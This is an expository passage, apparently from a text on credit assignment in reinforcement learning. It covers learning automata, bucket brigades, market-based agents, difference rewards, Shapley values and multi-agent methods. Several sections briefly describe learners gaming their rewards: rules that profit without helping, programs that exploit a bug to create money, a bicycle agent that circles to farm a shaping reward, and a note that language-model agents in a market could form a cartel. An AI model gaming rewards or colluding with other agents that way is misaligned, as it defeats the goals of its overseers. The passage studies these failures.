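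Feudal learning also works when modules lack a common vocabulary. A command starts out as an arbitrary label. If a subordinate gets a reward for going east whenever it receives command 3, that command comes to mean "go east". The manager must be able to check the result, but it doesn't need to know the subordinate's settings.

### Inferring the reward from a manager's choices

In a tree of learning automata, a reward for the final result can reach every level involved with very little mechanism. A learning automaton is a simple learner that keeps a probability for each of its options and adjusts these probabilities after each success or failure. Researchers have arranged automata in such trees since the 1980s. The top automaton picks one below it, which picks another, and so on until one picks an action. Every automaton on that path then receives the outcome.

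In *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal*, Armstrong (2026) considers trees in which only the top automaton sees the outcome. An example is a platform that sends users' requests to outside companies, each of which chooses among several AI models. Armstrong shows that a lower level can infer the outcome from whether the level above has just become more or less likely to choose that lower level.

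Suppose the platform chooses between companies X and Y with probability 0.5 each, and X chooses between models a and b in the same way. After a success, an automaton multiplies all its probabilities by 0.9 and adds 0.1 to the probability of the option it chose. After a failure, it multiplies the chosen option's probability by 0.9 and gives the remaining probability to the other option.

1. The platform picks X, X picks model a, and the request succeeds. The platform raises X's probability to 0.55. X treats the rise as a success and raises the probability of model a to 0.55.
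2. The platform picks X again, X picks model b, and the request fails. X's probability falls to 0.495. X treats the fall as a failure and lowers the probability of model b from 0.45 to 0.405.

Y's probability fell after the success and rose after the failure, which was the wrong direction both times. An automaton must therefore ignore any change that occurs when it was not on the path.

Armstrong proves that this inference is exact at every depth if each automaton's rule always raises the chosen option's probability after a success and never raises it after a failure. The tree then learns exactly like one that broadcasts the outcome to the whole path. In simulations with up to 16,384 possible actions and 300-digit arithmetic, all 4,150,000 inferences were correct. An earlier version with ordinary computer arithmetic got 0.8% of its inferences wrong, mostly because some changes were too small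 to register.

The method needs no separate reward message, but the feedback is no richer, because each level on the path still learns only whether the request succeeded. The method also requires that only one path is active at a time and that each automaton knows the exact direction of the change. A company that could only estimate its probability from the number of requests it received would sometimes get the direction wrong.

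### The bucket brigade

John Holland developed a scheme without managers, in which the parts pay each other. It applies to programs made of many rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Each rule has a strength, which works like a bank balance. As Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes it, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Every rule whose condition holds bids a fraction of its strength. Rules with more specific conditions bid a larger fraction.
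2. The highest bidders act, and each pays its bid to the rules that set up its condition on the previous step.
3. If a reward arrives, the rules active at that moment share it equally.

Suppose the café robot has a rule for driving to the counter, one for picking up a glass and one for carrying it to the table. Each rule starts with a strength of 40 and bids a quarter of its strength, and a delivered glass brings a reward of 20. The driving rule acts first, so its payment leaves the system. The table shows what happens if every run ends in a delivery.

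| Run | Pick-up rule pays driving rule | Carrying rule pays pick-up rule | Driving strength afterwards | Pick-up strength afterwards | Carrying strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 10 | 12.5 | 40 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 14.4 | 40.6 | 46.3 | 63.1 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 50.5 | 67.3 |
| After many runs | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

In the first run, only the carrying rule gains strength. Its higher bid in the second run strengthens the pick-up rule, and the driving rule first gains strength in the third. At each step, the system needs a record of only the previous step.

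A rule that pays its bid b, receives the reward r and then receives the next rule's bid b′ changes its strength by r + b′ − b, which has the same form as the temporal-difference error. If its bid is always a fraction k of its strength, the bid changes by k(r + b′ − b). A bid is therefore an estimate of value, and the payments move these estimates back along the chain of rules.

Holland notes that a reward needs about n repetitions to reach a rule n steps back, but a rule that stays active throughout an activity can shorten the delay. For example, a general "going home" rule is active both when a person sets out and when they arrive. It gains strength on arrival. The next time the rule that starts the journey is used, the "going home" rule passes some of that strength to it.

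### Rules that profit without helping

Holland considers a rule that sends the right message without doing the work. Suppose a faulty rule sends the message that the robot has picked up a glass when it hasn't. The carrying rule requires both that message and a glass in the robot's fingers, so it makes no bid. The faulty rule has paid for the right to act but receives nothing, so it eventually becomes too weak to compete. Holland leaves open what happens if a working rule and a faulty one act at the same time. If the carrying rule's payment were split equally, each would get half.

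Sharing the reward equally creates a similar problem. Suppose another rule blinks a light whenever the robot carries a glass. It is active when the reward of 20 arrives, so it receives 10 and profits if it bids less than that. If the blinking also startles customers and causes one delivery in five to fail, the café loses a fifth of its income, but the rule still receives 8 per trip on average and profits if it bids less than 8.

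Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, call this a tragedy of the commons, in which no one clearly owns the reward, so everyone can take from it. They think this helps explain why systems like Holland's rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules.

Their remedy is a system called Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. It consists of small computer programs, each with its own money, and follows two principles. The first is that everything has an owner. At each step, an auction sells the whole world to one program. Only that program may act on the world, collect any reward and sell the world in the next auction. The second principle is that money is conserved, so whatever one program pays, another receives.

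Under these rules, the blinking program must buy the world before it can act. If the carrying program would pay 20 for a world with a glass in the robot's hand, the blinking program must bid more, say 21. Blinking a light doesn't make the world more valuable, so the program can resell it for only 20, and it loses 1 each time until it goes bankrupt. As long as programs accept only profitable deals, a new program can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world.

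A Hayek program with enough money also makes a slightly altered copy of itself, gives the copy some starting money and takes a share of its profits. Hayek removes any program whose money falls below its starting sum. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) had already proposed such a market, in which the price of the right to act becomes an estimate of future reward and a newcomer can enter only if its expected reward exceeds that of its direct competitors.

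### Stacking two hundred blocks

Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. Hayek must copy the first stack onto the second by moving one block at a time among the last three stacks. It receives a reward only if it signals that it has finished and the copy is right. Copying a stack of 200 blocks can take thousands of moves, and a learner that moves at random would almost never receive a reward, so the researchers began with one-block stacks and increased the size as Hayek improved.

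Without a built-in function that counts correctly placed blocks, Hayek solved patterns of about 50 blocks. When the programs could use this function, Hayek solved patterns of 100 blocks almost every time, and the best run solved nearly 90% of patterns with 200 blocks in three colours. Hundreds of programs acted in sequence, and most specialised. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks, "stackers" added right ones, and "closers" declared the task finished.

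A neural network trained with temporal-difference errors managed four blocks without the counting function and eight with it. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs instead of a market of small ones, managed about four. These methods achieved those results only on an easier version of the task, in which the experimenters told the learner when it had finished. The counting function helped, but it can't explain Hayek's lead, since the rival methods had it too.

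The most informative tests broke one principle at a time. In one, the researchers chose each auction's winner by a lottery weighted by bid, so an owner could no longer be sure of keeping the world by bidding the most. Hayek then never solved puzzles with more than six blocks. When a rule change or a bug let programs create money, they exploited it and stopped cooperating on the puzzle. When taxes drained money too fast, the population collapsed into nearly random programs.

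The market couldn't find solutions that required a long new piece of code. Payments can reward a useful program once it exists, but they do little to help the system discover it. On Rubik's cube, Hayek stopped improving after a few days. In one series of runs, it solved at most the first layer and two more pieces. On Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a car from a traffic jam, it solved 15 of the 40 original problems across all runs, but at most nine in any one run.

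### Auctions that reward honest bids

Hayek relies on bankruptcy to correct bad bids. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) wanted rules under which every module would do best by bidding the true value of its action. They knew of no proof that earlier bidding schemes led the whole system to the best behaviour. Existing proofs for temporal-difference learning did not account for competition between modules.

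Suppose the right to act is worth 0.8 to one module and 0.6 to its closest rival. If winners pay their own bids, as in Holland's scheme, the first module should bid just over 0.6. The module that acted before it then receives about 0.6 for work worth 0.8.

In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The first module can then safely bid 0.8, the full value of the right to act, because it pays 0.6 with any winning bid. A lower bid would only risk losing, and a higher bid could only help it win at a price above 0.8.

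A sequence of such auctions raises another problem. If the previous module receives the winning bid of 0.8 while the winner pays 0.6, the system has created 0.2 that no module paid. The winner could even bid 100 and still pay 0.6, and earlier modules would learn that leading to this state is worth 100. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. If the previous module receives only 0.6, money is conserved, but earlier modules again learn too low a value for the state.

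Their solution is to make at least two copies of every module. The right to act is worth 0.8 to both copies, so both bid 0.8, and the winner pays exactly what it bid. For a module that wins at time t, the profit is

reward + γ × (highest bid at time t + 1) − (second-highest bid at time t),

where γ is the discount factor. Chang and colleagues proved that if all the others bid true values, no module can gain by doing otherwise, and that such bids lead the whole system to the best possible behaviour. They did not prove that learning modules will reach this state.

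The copies helped in practice. One test used a row of six positions with a reward of 0.8 at the far end. Without copies, none of the three versions of the system found the best policy. In the two that conserved money, modules bid close to zero. In the third, a bubble led the module for moving backwards to outbid the one for moving forwards. The most successful version used copies and passed on the second-highest bid. In another test, modules learned to pick two of six rotations and shifts to straighten a distorted digit so that an existing program could recognise it. They succeeded about 93% of the time.

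Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt Hayek's market with language models, using it in place of an orchestrator that directs the agents. The agents all use the same unchanging model but have different prompts. The highest bidder acts and pays the agent that acted before it. Rich agents produce altered copies, and the system replaces bankrupt agents with corrected versions. Each new agent bids slightly more than its rivals, which guarantees it one trial, and its bid never changes. Qi and colleagues also tried bids written by the model and bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best.

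On a set of mathematics problems, agents with specialised roles and short answers started at 15.9%. The best run reached 57.0%, but the average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single unrestricted agent with the same model. On financial research, the market averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent. Removing the auction lowered the score by 4.5 points, while no longer creating corrected versions of failed agents lowered it by 26.5. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from improving the population of agents, although their wealth helps to determine which ones survive.

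Conservation of money also doesn't rule out collusion. Payments within a group of agents cancel out, and Qi and colleagues note that a cartel can therefore survive as long as it doesn't lose money overall.

### Feedback that leaves other decisions alone

A reward sent to one part may still depend on a number that also affects the others. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) works out when feedback to different decisions is separate. Its example is a restaurant where one cook heats tortillas, a second adds meat and a third wraps the burritos. If customers fall ill from the meat, only the second cook should change anything.

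Let δₜ be the change that a learning algorithm makes in response to the decision at step t, x the record of what happened, and f the learner's decision-making parts before the change. Credit assignment is modular if

I(δ₁, …, δ_T | x, f) = 0, up to a constant.

Here I is the algorithmic mutual information, which measures how much a description of one change helps shorten a description of another. The changes may share only information that follows from x and f.

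No program can calculate this quantity in general, so Chang and colleagues replaced it with a test that needs no training run. They draw a diagram of every calculation in the learning algorithm and look for a hidden intermediate result that feeds into more than one change. If they find none, the algorithm meets the modularity criterion. To remain independent, the parts must also share no weights.

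| Type of algorithm | Shared intermediate result | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO | The sum that makes the actions' probabilities add up to 1 | No |
| Temporal-difference methods that look several steps ahead | A sum of estimates from several steps | No |
| Temporal-difference methods that look one step ahead | None, unless two states in the sequence lead to the same next state | Yes, if no two do |

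The last group includes the auctions with copied modules and Q-learning with a separate table entry for each action. It also includes deep Q-networks, but their actions normally share weights, so their parts are not independent.

Chang and colleagues tested whether this independence makes it easier to adapt to a new task. In one experiment, the best sequence of actions changed from A, B, C to A, B, D. The auction system adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, although both had learned the original task at about the same speed. It also adapted faster in the other eight experiments of this kind. Its lead was greatest when the last decision changed, because PPO partly unlearned the correct earlier decisions and had to relearn them.

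One-step feedback protects earlier decisions only temporarily. Suppose A, B and C all bid 0.8 and C stops earning a reward. If each update closes half the gap, C's bid falls to 0.4 after one run, while A and B stay at 0.8. After the next run, B's bid falls to 0.6, because the state it leads to now seems less valuable. The earlier decisions survive if D takes over before the losses spread far enough for rivals to outbid A or B. Chang and colleagues accept that independence holds only within a single update.

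They also tested a version of PPO with a separate network for each action, to see whether separate weights were enough. It adapted more slowly than the auction system in all nine experiments, which suggests that the independent feedback mattered too. But the two systems also differ in how they choose actions and estimate values, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the feedback.

In another experiment, each system learned one task, then a second, and then returned to the first. The auction system relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as ordinary PPO, but this time PPO with separate networks did just as well. Separate weights were apparently enough to prevent forgetting, even though the feedback did not meet the criterion.

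## Working out each member's share of a common reward

Programs in a market like Hayek learn what their work is worth from what others pay for it. In many teams, the members don't pay each other and receive one score for the whole team, as the café robot's three modules did when it dropped the glass. A learner can still sometimes work out each member's share by comparing the scores of different combinations of members, or by estimating what the team would have scored if one member had acted differently.

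### Modules that share one body

In *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, Rothkopf and Ballard (2010) considered an agent that pursues several goals at once, like someone late for a bus who has to run down the street without hitting anyone. Each goal has its own module, which tracks only the part of the situation that matters for that goal and estimates how much reward each action would bring. The modules share a body, so the agent can take only one action at a time. It adds up the modules' estimates for each action and chooses at random, favouring actions with high sums. It then receives the total reward for all the active goals, without a breakdown by goal.

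Each module keeps an estimate r̂ᵢ of its own reward. If G is the total and β is a learning rate between 0 and 1, the module updates its estimate to

(1 − β) r̂ᵢ + β (G − the sum of the other active modules' estimates).

The expression in brackets is what remains of the total once the others have had their estimated shares. Rearranging the rule gives

change in r̂ᵢ = β (G − the sum of all active modules' estimates).

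So every active module receives the same number, the prediction error for the total. The signal is still broadcast to all modules, but inactive ones don't use it.

Suppose module A contributes 4 to the reward whenever it is active, B contributes 1 and C contributes −2, and two modules are active at a time. The total reward is 5 for A and B, −1 for B and C, and 2 for A and C. All the estimates start at 0, and β is 0.5. On the first turn, the estimates for A and B sum to 0 and the reward is 5, so each estimate rises to 2.5. On the second turn, the estimates for B and C sum to 2.5 and the reward is −1, so each estimate falls by 1.75. A and C are active on the third turn, and then the cycle repeats.

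| After | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 3.13 | 0.75 | −1.13 |
| 2 cycles | 3.70 | 0.72 | −1.70 |
| 3 cycles | 3.92 | 0.86 | −1.92 |
| 5 cycles | 4.00 | 0.98 | −2.00 |
| True reward | 4 | 1 | −2 |

The estimates approach the true rewards because only one set of numbers fits all three totals. A's reward, for example, must be (5 + 2 + 1)/2 = 4. If all three modules were always active together, the agent would only receive a total of 3. The estimates would settle at 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3 just as the true rewards of 4, 1 and −2 do, so the error would be zero and learning would stop.

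Changing the combinations does not always help. Suppose there is a fourth module, D, and the agent always activates either A or B together with either C or D. This gives four different pairs, but adding 1 to the estimates for A and B and subtracting 1 from those for C and D leaves every total the same. Rothkopf and Ballard therefore require the combinations to be linearly independent, meaning that the totals must provide as many independent equations as there are modules.

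In their first simulation, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, collecting food and avoiding a predator. It earned 1 for each item of food and 0.5 for each step without a collision. Every 50 steps, the program picked a new set of three food modules out of 15 and one predator module out of five. With learning rates from 0.01 to 0.2, the estimates approached the true rewards. With a rate of 0.5 they did not, and the agent collected less reward. This happened because, at that rate, the update rule makes each of the four modules correct half of the error. Together they correct twice the error, so a total that was 2 too low becomes 2 too high and never settles.

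This simulation doesn't quite meet the requirement of linear independence. There were always three food modules and one predator module, so adding 0.1 to every food estimate and subtracting 0.3 from every predator estimate would leave all the totals unchanged. The accuracy of the estimates must therefore have depended partly on their starting values. Such shifts would not affect the agent's choices, because adding a constant to all of a module's rewards doesn't change which action is best.

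The fastest learner in the simulation gave each module its own learning rate, which was higher when the module's estimate was more uncertain. If a new module's estimate has a variance of 9 and an experienced module's has a variance of 1, the new module absorbs up to 90% of the error. With a single rate, the experienced module would lose much of what it had learned every time it was combined with a new one.

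In the second simulation, which had a more suitable design, a person walked along a path with three possible tasks: staying on the path, avoiding obstacles and picking up litter. Two or three tasks were active in each episode. After 1,000 episodes, the modules' reward estimates were close to the true values of 0.8 for being on the path, 1 for not hitting an obstacle and 4 for picking up litter. Earlier work on the same problem had given each module its own reward. Rothkopf and Ballard conclude that learning the value of each goal is possible because the learner pursues several at once, although this usually looks like a complication.

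The method assumes that the total reward is the sum of a fixed contribution from each module. Suppose the café robot drops a glass only when the planner chooses the route with the threshold and the grip is also weak. Then neither module contributes a fixed amount, and no set of estimates can fit all the totals.

### The score without one member

On a crowded road, drivers who each pursue their own gain can lower the group's total. Suppose x of ten drivers use a road and each gains 10 − x, while those who stay home gain nothing. The group earns G = x(10 − x), which is highest at 25, with five drivers on the road. But drivers who care only about their own gain keep joining as long as that gain is positive. They stop at nine, when each gains 1 and the group earns 9, because a tenth driver would gain nothing.

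Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, analysed a reward that avoids this outcome. It is now usually known as the difference reward:

Dᵢ = G(all) − G(all without i).

With seven drivers on the road, the group earns 21. Without one of them it would earn 24, so each driver's D is 21 − 24 = −3. Each driver gains 3 but reduces the reward of each of the other six by 1. Drivers therefore start to leave. With six on the road, D is 24 − 25 = −1, and another leaves. With five, D is 25 − 24 = +1, so they stay, and a sixth driver who joined would get −1. As long as the drivers do not all react at once, traffic settles at five drivers, which earns the group the most.

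This works because D and G always agree on whether a change by one member is an improvement. Let a and b be two actions open to member i, and let o be everything that i does not affect. Then

D(b, o) − D(a, o) = [G(b, o) − G(o)] − [G(a, o) − G(o)] = G(b, o) − G(a, o).

When i alone changes its action, the score without i stays the same, so D and G rise or fall by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call a member's reward "factored" if it always moves in the same direction as G when only that member changes its action. They prove that a reward is factored exactly when it can be written as a function of G and of things the member can't affect, and rises with G when those things stay the same. G itself meets this condition, so broadcasting it to everyone also gives each member a factored reward.

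If a member's action influences the others, the subtracted score must also exclude that influence. Wolpert and Tumer do this by setting everything the member affected to a fixed value, such as zero, even if the resulting situation could never occur. This requires only knowing what did happen and having a formula for G, not simulating how events would have unfolded without the member. They named the resulting reward "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never existed.

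### Why the difference is easier to learn from

A member that receives G has to detect its own effect among the other members' effects, like the coin-flipping units that all received the same total. Wolpert and Tumer define the learnability of a reward as its sensitivity to the member's own behaviour divided by its sensitivity to the behaviour of others. Subtracting the score without i from G leaves the numerator unchanged and usually makes the denominator much smaller.

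Suppose there are 100 roads like the one above, each with its own ten drivers, and every driver tosses a coin to decide whether to use the road. For any one driver, the others' choices give G a standard deviation of about 34, almost all of it from other roads. The other roads cancel out of D, which has a standard deviation of 3 for a driver who uses the road and is always 0 for one who stays at home. A driver would need 250 times as many days with G as with D to measure the effect of using the road with the same precision. With only one road, the driver would need just 2.5 times as many, because the noise in G would all come from drivers on that road, and D depends on their choices too, since they determine whether another car does harm.

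A reward that depended only on a member's own action would contain no noise from the others, but it could easily conflict with G. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, the group's score is the product of two members' numbers. Raising one number raises the score if the other number is positive and lowers it if the other is negative, so a reward that ignores the other number cannot always favor the change that improves the score.

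Agreement with G also does not guarantee the best outcome. If two waiters can move a heavy table only by lifting together, and neither is lifting, a waiter who tries alone gets a D of 0, although G would rise if both lifted. Extra rewards that guide the learners towards such joint actions may help, and Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combine them with difference rewards in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

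### A thousand commuters and ten rovers

In *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion*, Tumer, Welch and Agogino (2008) tested three kinds of reward on 1,000 simulated drivers. Each driver chose one of nine departure times. Traffic in the middle period was worth the most to the city, but each period had room for only 250 cars. Each driver kept a running estimate of the reward for each departure time and picked the time with the highest estimate, except for one time in twenty, when it chose at random.

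Drivers who received the city's total score learned very slowly and ended up spread almost at random, because the choices of the other 999 drivers masked the effect of each driver's own. Drivers who received only the score of their own period did well at first. After about 70 rounds, too many of them had crowded into the popular periods, and the city's score fell. Drivers who received the difference reward soon came close to the best possible result.

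*Agent Reward Shaping for Alleviating Traffic Congestion* (Tumer and Agogino, 2006) gives figures for two such problems, one about departure times and one about routes.

| What each driver received | Result as a percentage of the optimum |
|---|---|
| A difference-type reward | 93–96 |
| The score of the whole system | 63–68 |
| A reward for the driver's own result | 48–72 |
| Nothing (random choices) | 62–64 |

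In another experiment by Tumer and colleagues, all the drivers wanted to arrive in the middle period, and the group's score was their total punctuality. Traffic jams reduced the road's capacity, so if 300 cars tried to use a period with room for 250, only 205 got through. Drivers who pursued their own punctuality reached 0.75 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is optimal, while those with difference rewards reached about 0.9 and so were more punctual on average.

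An exact difference reward was hard to calculate in this experiment because removing one car changes the traffic in every later period until the jam clears. The researchers instead took each driver's punctuality and subtracted an estimate of the harm to the people that driver held up. This estimate is accurate when traffic is already close to optimal, and it evidently worked well enough to bring traffic to that point.

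The drivers in these simulations had no interests apart from the rewards the researchers gave them. Tumer and colleagues acknowledge that a human driver might gain by ignoring such a program's advice. Proper and Tumer (2013), in *Coordinating actions in congestion problems*, found that the benefits shrink gradually as more members switch to pursuing their own interests.

Self-interested learners also improved quickly at first in Agogino and Tumer's *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, which simulated ten exploration rovers collecting information about points of interest. An observation was worth the point's value divided by the squared distance to the rover, and only the closest rover's observation counted. Suppose a point has a value of 100 and the two closest rovers are 5 and 10 units away. The closest provides 100/25 = 4. Without it, the team would still get 100/100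 = 1 from the other rover, so the closest rover's difference reward is 4 − 1 = 3 and the other's is 0.

Rovers rewarded for all their own observations quickly learned to drive towards points of interest, but then stopped improving. Rovers that received the team's score learned more slowly and eventually overtook them. Rovers with difference rewards did best by a wide margin, and across all the experiments they outperformed those with the team's score by up to 600%. When the researchers used thirty rovers and moved the points at the start of every episode, the rovers rewarded for their own observations did especially badly, probably because they gathered around valuable points that others were already observing.

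### A fair share can be a bad incentive

Difference rewards generally do not add up to what the group earned. If two waiters lift a table together and this is worth 1, each has a difference reward of 1, because neither could have lifted it alone, so their rewards add up to 2. With seven drivers on the road, the difference rewards add up to −21, although the group earns 21.

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's score among its members so that the shares always sum to the total. A member's share, called the Shapley value, is the amount their arrival adds to the score when members join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of joining.

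Suppose a café earns 6 if a cook and at least one of two waiters come to work, and nothing otherwise. The three people can arrive in six orders. In the four orders where the cook is not first, a waiter is already there and the cook's arrival adds 6, so the cook's Shapley value is 6 × 4/6 = 4. A given waiter adds 6 only by arriving straight after a cook who came first, which happens in one order, so each waiter's value is 6 × 1/6 = 1. The difference rewards are 6 for the cook and 0 for each waiter. The zeros are correct if one waiter is thinking of going home, but misleading if both are, because the café would earn nothing without them.

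However, Shapley values fail on the crowded road. The first driver to join adds 9, the next adds 7, and so on down to −3 for the seventh. Each of the seven is equally likely to be in any position, so each driver's Shapley value is the average of these amounts, which is 3. This is the same as the selfish reward of 10 − x, which led nine drivers onto the road. Shapley values divide the group's earnings fairly, but they can still mislead the learner, because a driver deciding whether to stay needs to know how the group's earnings would change if they left.

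Shapley values also take a lot of computation because they require the score of every possible subgroup. That is 1,024 scores for ten members and more than a billion for thirty, whereas difference rewards for thirty members require only 31. Averaging over a random sample of orders makes Shapley values practical to estimate, but each order of thirty members still requires thirty scores, most of them for groups that never worked together.

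### Learning what would have happened

Designers often have no formula for the group's score, but a learner can estimate how good other actions would have been. It also helps to compare a member's action with its usual behaviour instead of removing the member entirely. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, proposed a reward of this kind called "aristocrat utility", which subtracts the average score over the actions the member might have taken. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, this is approximately the difference reward with the highest learnability.

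COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, combines this idea with a learned critic. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018. During training, the critic sees the situation s and the actions of all the agents, and learns to predict the team's future reward Q. The advantage of agent i's action aᵢ, given the others' actions o, is

Aᵢ = Q(s, aᵢ, o) − Σ πᵢ(a) Q(s, a, o),

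where the sum runs over all the actions a that agent i could have taken and πᵢ(a) is the probability of each.

Suppose six other drivers are on the road and driver i joins them half the time. The critic predicts a common reward of 21 if i joins and 24 if i stays at home, an average of 22.5. Joining has an advantage of −1.5, and staying at home has an advantage of +1.5. As with the baseline in REINFORCE, subtracting this average leaves the expected update unchanged, but if the critic's predictions are wrong, the credit will be wrong. The agents need the critic only during training, and afterwards each acts on its own observations.

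Value-decomposition networks (VDN), which Peter Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead give each agent a network that estimates a value Qᵢ for each of its own actions. VDN assumes that the team's value is the sum of these estimates and trains the networks so that the sum matches the team's rewards. If the sum is 2 too low, every agent's estimate receives the same error of 2. VDN uses Rothkopf and Ballard's rule, but with neural networks in place of tables and values in place of immediate rewards. Like the original rule, it can separate the agents' contributions only if their situations and actions vary enough.

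QMIX (Tabish Rashid and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the assumption that the agents' values simply add up to the team's value. It uses a network to combine them in a way that can depend on the situation. The only restriction is that the team's value must never fall when one agent's value rises. Each agent can therefore pick its own best action, and together these will be the team's best action according to the estimates. Backpropagation through the combining network also gives each agent its own error, which is larger when that agent's value has more effect on the team's value in that situation.

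The restriction rules out some simple tasks. Suppose a table needs exactly one of two waiters, Anna and Ben, so the team earns 1 if one goes and 0 if both or neither do. If Anna's value for going is at least as high as her value for staying, QMIX must give "both go" at least as high a value as "only Ben goes", although the first earns 0 and the second earns 1. If her value for staying is at least as high, QMIX must give "neither goes" at least as high a value as "only Anna goes", which is wrong for the same reason. VDN also fails, because its best fit when the four cases are equally common predicts 0.5 for each. Both methods need something in the situation, such as which waiter is closer, to tell the agents apart.

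COMA and QMIX became known for their results in the strategy game StarCraft. Each agent controlled one unit, such as a soldier or vehicle, in a small battle. COMA won more often than versions in which each agent had its own critic. QMIX then beat VDN in StarCraft II, particularly in battles with different types of units, and became a standard method for comparison.

Later work cast doubt on how much credit assignment had contributed to these victories. In 2021, Chao Yu and colleagues reported that PPO performed as well as QMIX or better on most of the same battles. Their agents learned from the team's reward and a common estimate of value, without dividing the reward into shares. In 2022, Benjamin Ellis and colleagues showed that agents could win some of the battles without observing the battlefield, by learning which action to take at each moment. The benchmark therefore tested cooperation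 less than its designers had hoped. The teams were also small, with at most a few dozen members. Since the noise from a shared reward grows with the size of the team, explicit shares should matter more for hundreds of agents than for ten.

### Less detail, better credit

Learned comparisons can also divide credit over time. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, trained a single agent to estimate whether it would still have received a later reward if it had acted differently. The contribution of action a to an outcome u is

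w = P(a | u)/π(a) − 1.

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent normally takes action a in that situation, and P(a | u) is the probability that it took a, given that outcome u later occurred.

Suppose an agent picks up a key half the time, and only the key opens a door with treasure behind it. Whenever the agent gets the treasure, it has picked up the key, so w is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 for picking it up and 0/0.5 − 1 = −1 for leaving it. If the agent is equally likely to find apples with or without the key, w is 0 for the apples, and they don't affect what it learns about the key. REINFORCE would multiply the eligibility of picking up the key by the reward for the apples as well, which adds noise.

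The result depends on how finely the agent describes the outcome. An earlier method used the exact state in which the reward arrived. If that state includes a trace of everything the agent did, such as footprints in the sand, every earlier action looks necessary for reaching it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when each sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method becomes identical to REINFORCE and is just as noisy. They also prove, in a simplified setting with one decision and one later reward, that the estimates are least noisy when the agent describes the outcome by the reward alone, and become noisier as the description includes more about earlier actions.

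Richer information can therefore make credit assignment worse if the learner has to explain details that are irrelevant to the reward. But a single number can be too coarse. If a treasure and an apple are both worth 1, the agent can't tell from the reward which one the key helped to obtain. It needs a description that distinguishes the two objects but leaves out the footprints.

### Where the knowledge comes from

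All these methods combine the common reward with other knowledge. Rothkopf and Ballard's modules need to work in varied combinations, the simulated drivers needed a formula for the group's score, and COMA needs a model of the reward other actions would have brought. Without a formula or model, designers may be able to rerun the team with one member changed, which is easier with the steps of a language-model pipeline than with commuters.

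Demski argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that a learner must have a part that learns to predict if it has to acquire this knowledge for itself. Predictions can be corrected by comparing them with what happens, as with the café robot's estimate of the distance to the glass, but corrections to actions have to come from the predictive part. In actor-critic learning, for example, a rise or fall in the critic's prediction shows whether the actor's last action was good.

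Demski argues that even "model-free" methods rely on assumptions that serve as a model. Many of them divide experience into episodes, such as single games of chess, and assume that no move affects the reward in a later game. An animal cannot divide its life this way. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE are a partial exception, because they can work without episodes, though with more noise. Evolution is another exception, because a genome's success is itself the number of its descendants, but no animal can learn from that number during its own lifetime.

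To judge which of its parts deserve credit, a complex learner needs a good model, but building that model may be most of what it has to learn. The cases here suggest that the model can sometimes be much simpler than the learner. Rothkopf and Ballard's modules needed only a table of expected rewards, and a rover needed only its own distance and that of the next closest rover.

Their modules also complicate the idea that the observed outcome shows how to correct each prediction. Each module predicts its own reward, but the agent observes only the sum. If A and B predict a total of 3 and the agent receives 5, at least one prediction was wrong, but the error of 2 does not show which. Learning to predict therefore also poses a structural credit assignment problem, which the modules can solve only when the agent later uses A without B.

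## Reward shaping and human approval

A critic has to learn from experience which situations are promising. A designer or trainer often knows this in advance and can convey it through shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for progress toward the goal. The signal is still a single number sent to the whole learner, but it arrives more often, so credit for each reward is divided among fewer decisions.

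### A bicycle that rode in circles

In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. At each moment, it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), points out that a punishment for turning the handlebars slightly to the right doesn't show whether the program should have left them alone or turned them much further.

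The program received a punishment only when the bicycle fell over, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. But Randløv also sees an advantage in such limited feedback. A program can learn tasks that no person knows how to do, because the trainer only has to specify which states are good and which are bad.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then gave the program a goal to ride to. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to their description, quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

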